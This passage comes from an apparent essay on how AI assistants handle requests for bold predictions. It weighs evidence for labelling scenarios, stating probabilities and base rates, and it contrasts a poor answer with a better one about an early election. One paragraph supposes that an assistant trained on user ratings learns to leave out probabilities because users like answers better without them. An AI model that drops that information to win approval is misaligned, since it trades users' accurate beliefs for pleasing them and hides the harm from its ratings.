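The assistant can then choose which surprise to describe. A sensible choice is the most likely outcome that would still be surprising, unless the user asks for something wilder. The answer should make clear that the story is a scenario and give the probability of its outcome. It should also name the most likely outcome overall, since a user who reads only about a surprise, such as an election, can't tell what was more likely to happen. If the answer lists several surprises, it should give the chance that at least one of them happens, which can be high even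 when each is unlikely.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, or something close to them:

| Step | Closest evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge what the user wants | Developers' rules separate sincere claims from fiction | Reasoned |
| Start from the base rate | This instruction barely changed models' accuracy on ordinary questions | Tested, with little or no gain |
| Estimate before writing the story | People gave higher estimates after explaining an outcome | Tested on people, not on assistants |
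| Label the scenario | Some readers of *AI 2027* overlooked its statements of uncertainty | Reasoned, and probably too weak alone |
| Give the probability | People took an outcome described as "possible" to be far likelier than it was | Reasoned |
| Name the likeliest outcome | Explaining a plausible rival helped baseball fans, but opposite scenarios didn't help sales forecasters | Mixed |
| Give the chance of at least one surprise | Follows from arithmetic | Effect on readers unknown |

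Telling a model to consider base rates may still be worthwhile, despite the weak result. Those experiments used plain questions, to which a model may already apply base rates without being told. A request for a surprise encourages it to abandon them. It is unclear whether the instruction helps more in that case, but it is easy to include.

### Two answers to the same request

Suppose a user asks for a bold prediction about the government's year. This would be a poor answer:

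> This government won't last the year. In March, the junior coalition partner walks out over the budget. The prime minister hangs on without a majority until June, then resigns along with the whole cabinet. The budget vote is the one to watch, because it sets off the rest.

The answer presents an outcome with a 1% chance as certain. Each event leads naturally to the next, which makes the story more believable, but each added event makes the exact sequence less likely. The last sentence gives the user something to watch for, as though the rest were settled. Changing "won't" to "might not" would make the answer defensible but not much more informative, because "might" can mean any probability from 1% to 50%.

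The assistant could also fail in the opposite direction by answering that politics is complicated and nobody can know the future. That answer applies to every forecast and ignores the user's request.

A better answer would be:

> My bold pick is an early election. It's a long shot, at about 4%, since only 8 of 200 comparable years had one. The most likely result by far, at 80%, is that the government carries on unchanged. The path to an early election could start in March, if the junior coalition partner rejects the budget. The prime minister, tired of bargaining, might then ask voters for a majority, and campaign posters would be up by May. If you want something wilder, I can describe how the government might collapse outright, which has about a 1% chance.

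The user still gets a bold prediction and a story. The probabilities come first and take up two sentences, so someone who stops reading early will have seen them. The answer also gives the source of the 4%, so the user can object that those 200 years aren't a good comparison.

The 4% covers every route to an early election, so this story is much less likely than that. A careful reader will understand this from "here's how we could get there", but in a longer story the assistant should say it outright.

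If the user had asked for three surprises, the assistant could have listed a reshuffle, an early election and a collapse, and given a 20% chance that one of them would happen. The 20% is the sum of the three probabilities, because only one outcome counts each year.

### Do caveats spoil the fun?

If every sentence of a story carries a warning, the user will stop reading and may learn to ask for predictions with "no disclaimers". This is a good reason to keep the forecast short and separate from the story, which can then be as vivid as possible.

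The concern that people may enjoy a surprising prediction less when they see its probability is a fairly weak reason to leave the forecast out. Saxo says plainly that its annual list of outrageous predictions isn't a forecast, and the list still gets attention every December. Long odds can also be part of the appeal, as they are in a bet on an outsider. None of the experiments here measured this effect on enjoyment, so developers who worry about it should test it.

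Developers shouldn't rely on users' ratings alone. The students who read Goodwin and colleagues' scenarios rated them highly but made worse forecasts. An assistant trained on ratings like these could learn to leave out the probability because users liked the answer better without it, and the ratings would not show that users' estimates had become worse.

### Don't users already know it's a game?

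Many users surely know that a wild prediction is unlikely to come true, and someone who asks for one at a party doesn't need a lesson in probability. But familiarity with forecasting protects people less than one might expect. The students in the sales experiment were taking a course in forecasting. In the trial of the biased assistant, Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on people's forecasting skill, although they measured skill with only a few quick questions.

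Assistants may also be more persuasive than other sources of wild predictions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. It cites a 2022 review of about 60 studies, which found that users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it properly. A user who would dismiss "the government will collapse" may take it more seriously after reading three well-written paragraphs about the budget.

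The prediction may reach people who never saw the request. They will still see a sentence such as "it's a long shot, at about 4%" if it is in the same paragraph as the prediction.

### Are invented numbers worse than none?

A harder objection to answer is that a model can produce "4%" as easily as "15%", and if it has no good basis for either, the number will seem more precise to the user than it should.

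But readers who get a prediction without a number still form their own estimate, which can be worse than an inflated one. Suppose the true chance of an early election is 4%. A user who believes an inflated 15% has an expected Brier score 0.012 higher (worse) than the best possible. A user who is told only that an election is "possible" and takes this to mean 50% has a score 0.21 higher, about 17 times the error. The inflated number would help this user but hurt one who had already guessed 5%, so whether it helps overall depends on how users interpret answers without numbers.

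The assistant can make its numbers more trustworthy by saying where they come from. A user can challenge "about 4%, from 8 of 200 comparable years" more easily than a bare "4%". If there are no comparable cases, the assistant should say so and give a wide range, or only a comparison such as "less likely than a reshuffle". Even a range as wide as "somewhere between 1% and 10%" rules out the 50% that the user might have assumed.

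Developers can also train models to give better probabilities. Ye and colleagues' training lowered a model's Brier score, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better. Giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.771. The untrained model did only slightly better than that, which supports the objection, but the improvement shows that training can reduce this weakness. Before an assistant gives users probabilities, its developer should check them against real outcomes, including those of rare events.

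### When an answer needs no probability

A novelist who wants a plot about a falling government doesn't need to know that real governments fall in one year out of a hundred, and a teacher who wants a debate topic doesn't need a probability either. If a user asks what would have happened if an old election had gone the other way, a probability would add nothing, because no outcome could ever settle the question.

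Probabilities can also hinder people who are preparing for trouble. If an embassy asks for five ways a government might fall, to check its evacuation plan, it wants the list to cover different kinds of crisis. If the assistant gives each one a probability of 0.2%, the staff might skip the exercise. The assistant can write the scenarios first and offer probabilities when the embassy has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

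An assistant should give more weight to how the user plans to use the answer than to how the request sounds. Someone may ask for a gripping story about a collapse, enjoy it, and then ask whether to sell their government bonds. Only the second request requires a probability, so before discussing the bonds, the assistant should say that the collapse was fiction and that its real chance is about 1%.
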